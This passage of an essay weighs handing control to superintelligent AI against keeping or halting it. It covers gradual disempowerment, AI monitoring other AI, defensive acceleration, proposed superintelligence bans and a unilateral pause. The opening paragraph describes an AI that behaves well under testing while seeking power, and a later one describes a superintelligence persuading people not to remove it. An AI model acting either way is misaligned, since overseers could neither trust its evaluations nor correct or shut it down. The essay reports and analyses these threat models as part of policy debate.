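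Developers could test an AI on smaller decisions first. But an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it got it. Suppose a system is as likely to be trustworthy as not. A trustworthy system would pass the tests 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one would pass 20% of the time because it could often tell that it was being tested. A system that passed would still have a 17% chance of being untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy system could always recognise a test, we would learn almost nothing from a pass. Alexander's condition that we satisfy ourselves about the AI's alignment is therefore much weaker than requiring the AI to actually be aligned.

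Even a perfectly reliable AI might have no right to rule, just as a surgeon who knows best still needs the patient's consent. Amodei similarly argues that an autocracy might decide faster than a democracy but would not be worth the loss of self-determination. In the Blue Rose poll, most Americans wanted humans to make all major decisions. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes "I do not consent" and argues that humanity has no single will for an AI to follow. People want incompatible things, and an arrangement that settled their conflicts permanently would make some of them permanent losers.

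A defender of handover could propose putting it to a vote. That would help, but democracies protect people who lose a vote partly by holding another election, and a permanent handover would rule that out.

It is worth accepting much more risk in handing over power if people can take it back. Suppose a century of human government is worth 100, a century of good AI government is worth 120, and bad AI government is worth nothing. If nobody could ever remove the AI, handing over would make sense only if the chance of its being bad was below 17%. If people could notice the mistake and remove the AI after five years, a bad choice would still leave them with 95, and handing over would make sense if that chance was below 80%. A country that lets a central bank set interest rates relies on this kind of safeguard, since its parliament can change the law.

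People probably could not dismiss a superintelligence, because it might persuade them not to try. Some benefits of handing over control also depend on the handover being permanent. An AI that kept the peace between nuclear powers would be of little use if any of them could switch it off just before attacking. But this is a reason to give up control of a specific task such as peacekeeping, not of schools or taxes.

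The best argument for a complete handover is the one the lab employee gave Teslo, that the alternative is worse. If people with superintelligent tools were likely to destroy themselves, objections about consent would carry less weight, just as a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. But the argument depends on the belief that nobody can stop superintelligence, so anyone who thinks a halt is possible can reject both extinction and handover.

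### Losing influence without a handover

People could also lose control without ever deciding to give it up. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could remove that need step by step:

1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI, and those that refuse lose customers.
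2. Governments get less of their revenue from wages and more from the owners of AI, so they depend less on ordinary citizens.
3. The owners use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.
4. People keep the right to vote, but have little else to bargain with.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence for the second step. Governments that get most of their money from oil often collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Its example suggests that people can protect themselves if they act while they still have influence, for instance through public ownership of part of the AI industry.

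Gradual disempowerment is a serious problem for the argument from better decisions, because each step towards it may improve decisions. A ministry with 50 officials who can each check 20 decisions a day can check 1,000 in total. If AI then lets the ministry make 100,000 better decisions a day, the officials can check only 1% of them. They no longer know what the government is doing, even though no one has handed it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand the finance and politics that govern their lives. Gradual disempowerment also weakens Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks, since governing consists largely of doing tasks.

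Ball replies that believers in the silent consensus keep overestimating how fast this will happen. Five or ten years ago, he says, they would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause much more unemployment. This is fair evidence that displacement is slower than they thought, but little evidence of where it ends. Ball concedes that if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go.

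### What it takes to keep control

Supporters of human control need a way to supervise AI and a reason to think that those who supervise it won't fall behind. Mowshowitz says that Boaz Barak, who now works on AI safety at OpenAI, wants people to use AI to monitor other AI, and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can't endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path will quickly lead to a loss of control. His approach would need a limit on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

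The principles in OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* include individual autonomy in the use of AI, even if it means some loss of security and economic growth, and the primacy of human institutions in directing world affairs. This is a sensible answer to the charge of irrationality, because people often accept losses to keep things they value. But a country that accepts slower growth may lose out to one that does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI will hold back from further scaling if necessary, but that it can't solve the problem alone and needs international coordination.

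Buterin has proposed a different way to keep power in human hands. In 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. With better defences, people would have less need of a single powerful guardian, human or artificial. Both techno-optimists and people who fear engineered germs can support this wholeheartedly.

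The proposal assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, which is easier with air filters than with AI. Ball describes how advanced AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's infrastructure in October 2026, which set off an urgent effort to repair them. Attackers could use the same ability to break in, so defenders benefit only if they find the flaws first and people install the repairs. Even good defences might be too weak against a superintelligence that could invent attacks nobody had prepared for. Buterin saw this limit, and in 2025 he suggested that if milder rules weren't enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

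### What it takes to stop

In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the chain of claims behind the case for stopping. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal. They add that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent it. Someone who gave each of the first four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the risk from building superintelligence at 41%. That is far more risk than most of the calculations about longer life would justify, so a reader could want a halt without being nearly certain of the claims or accepting Jonas's rule of always acting on the bad forecast.

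In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put this position into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects to the ban's breadth. A ban that covers precursors may include products people already use, but one that covers only finished superintelligence might come too late.

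In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This addresses Amodei's worry more directly, but it would also be hard to define. The Straits Times reports that Claude already wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Lawmakers would have to decide how much human direction such work requires, and inspectors would have to check that it was given. An American law wouldn't bind companies in China, so a lasting halt would need a treaty and a way to verify compliance.

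A company could act before any government does. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. Irving argues that a promise to pause if others do may be no easier to obtain, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. If no rival joined, a 3.6-month pause would put the company behind by about one doubling of METR's time horizon at the recent pace. The pause would also give everyone some evidence about whether rivals would refuse to stop, as supporters of both racing and handover usually assume.
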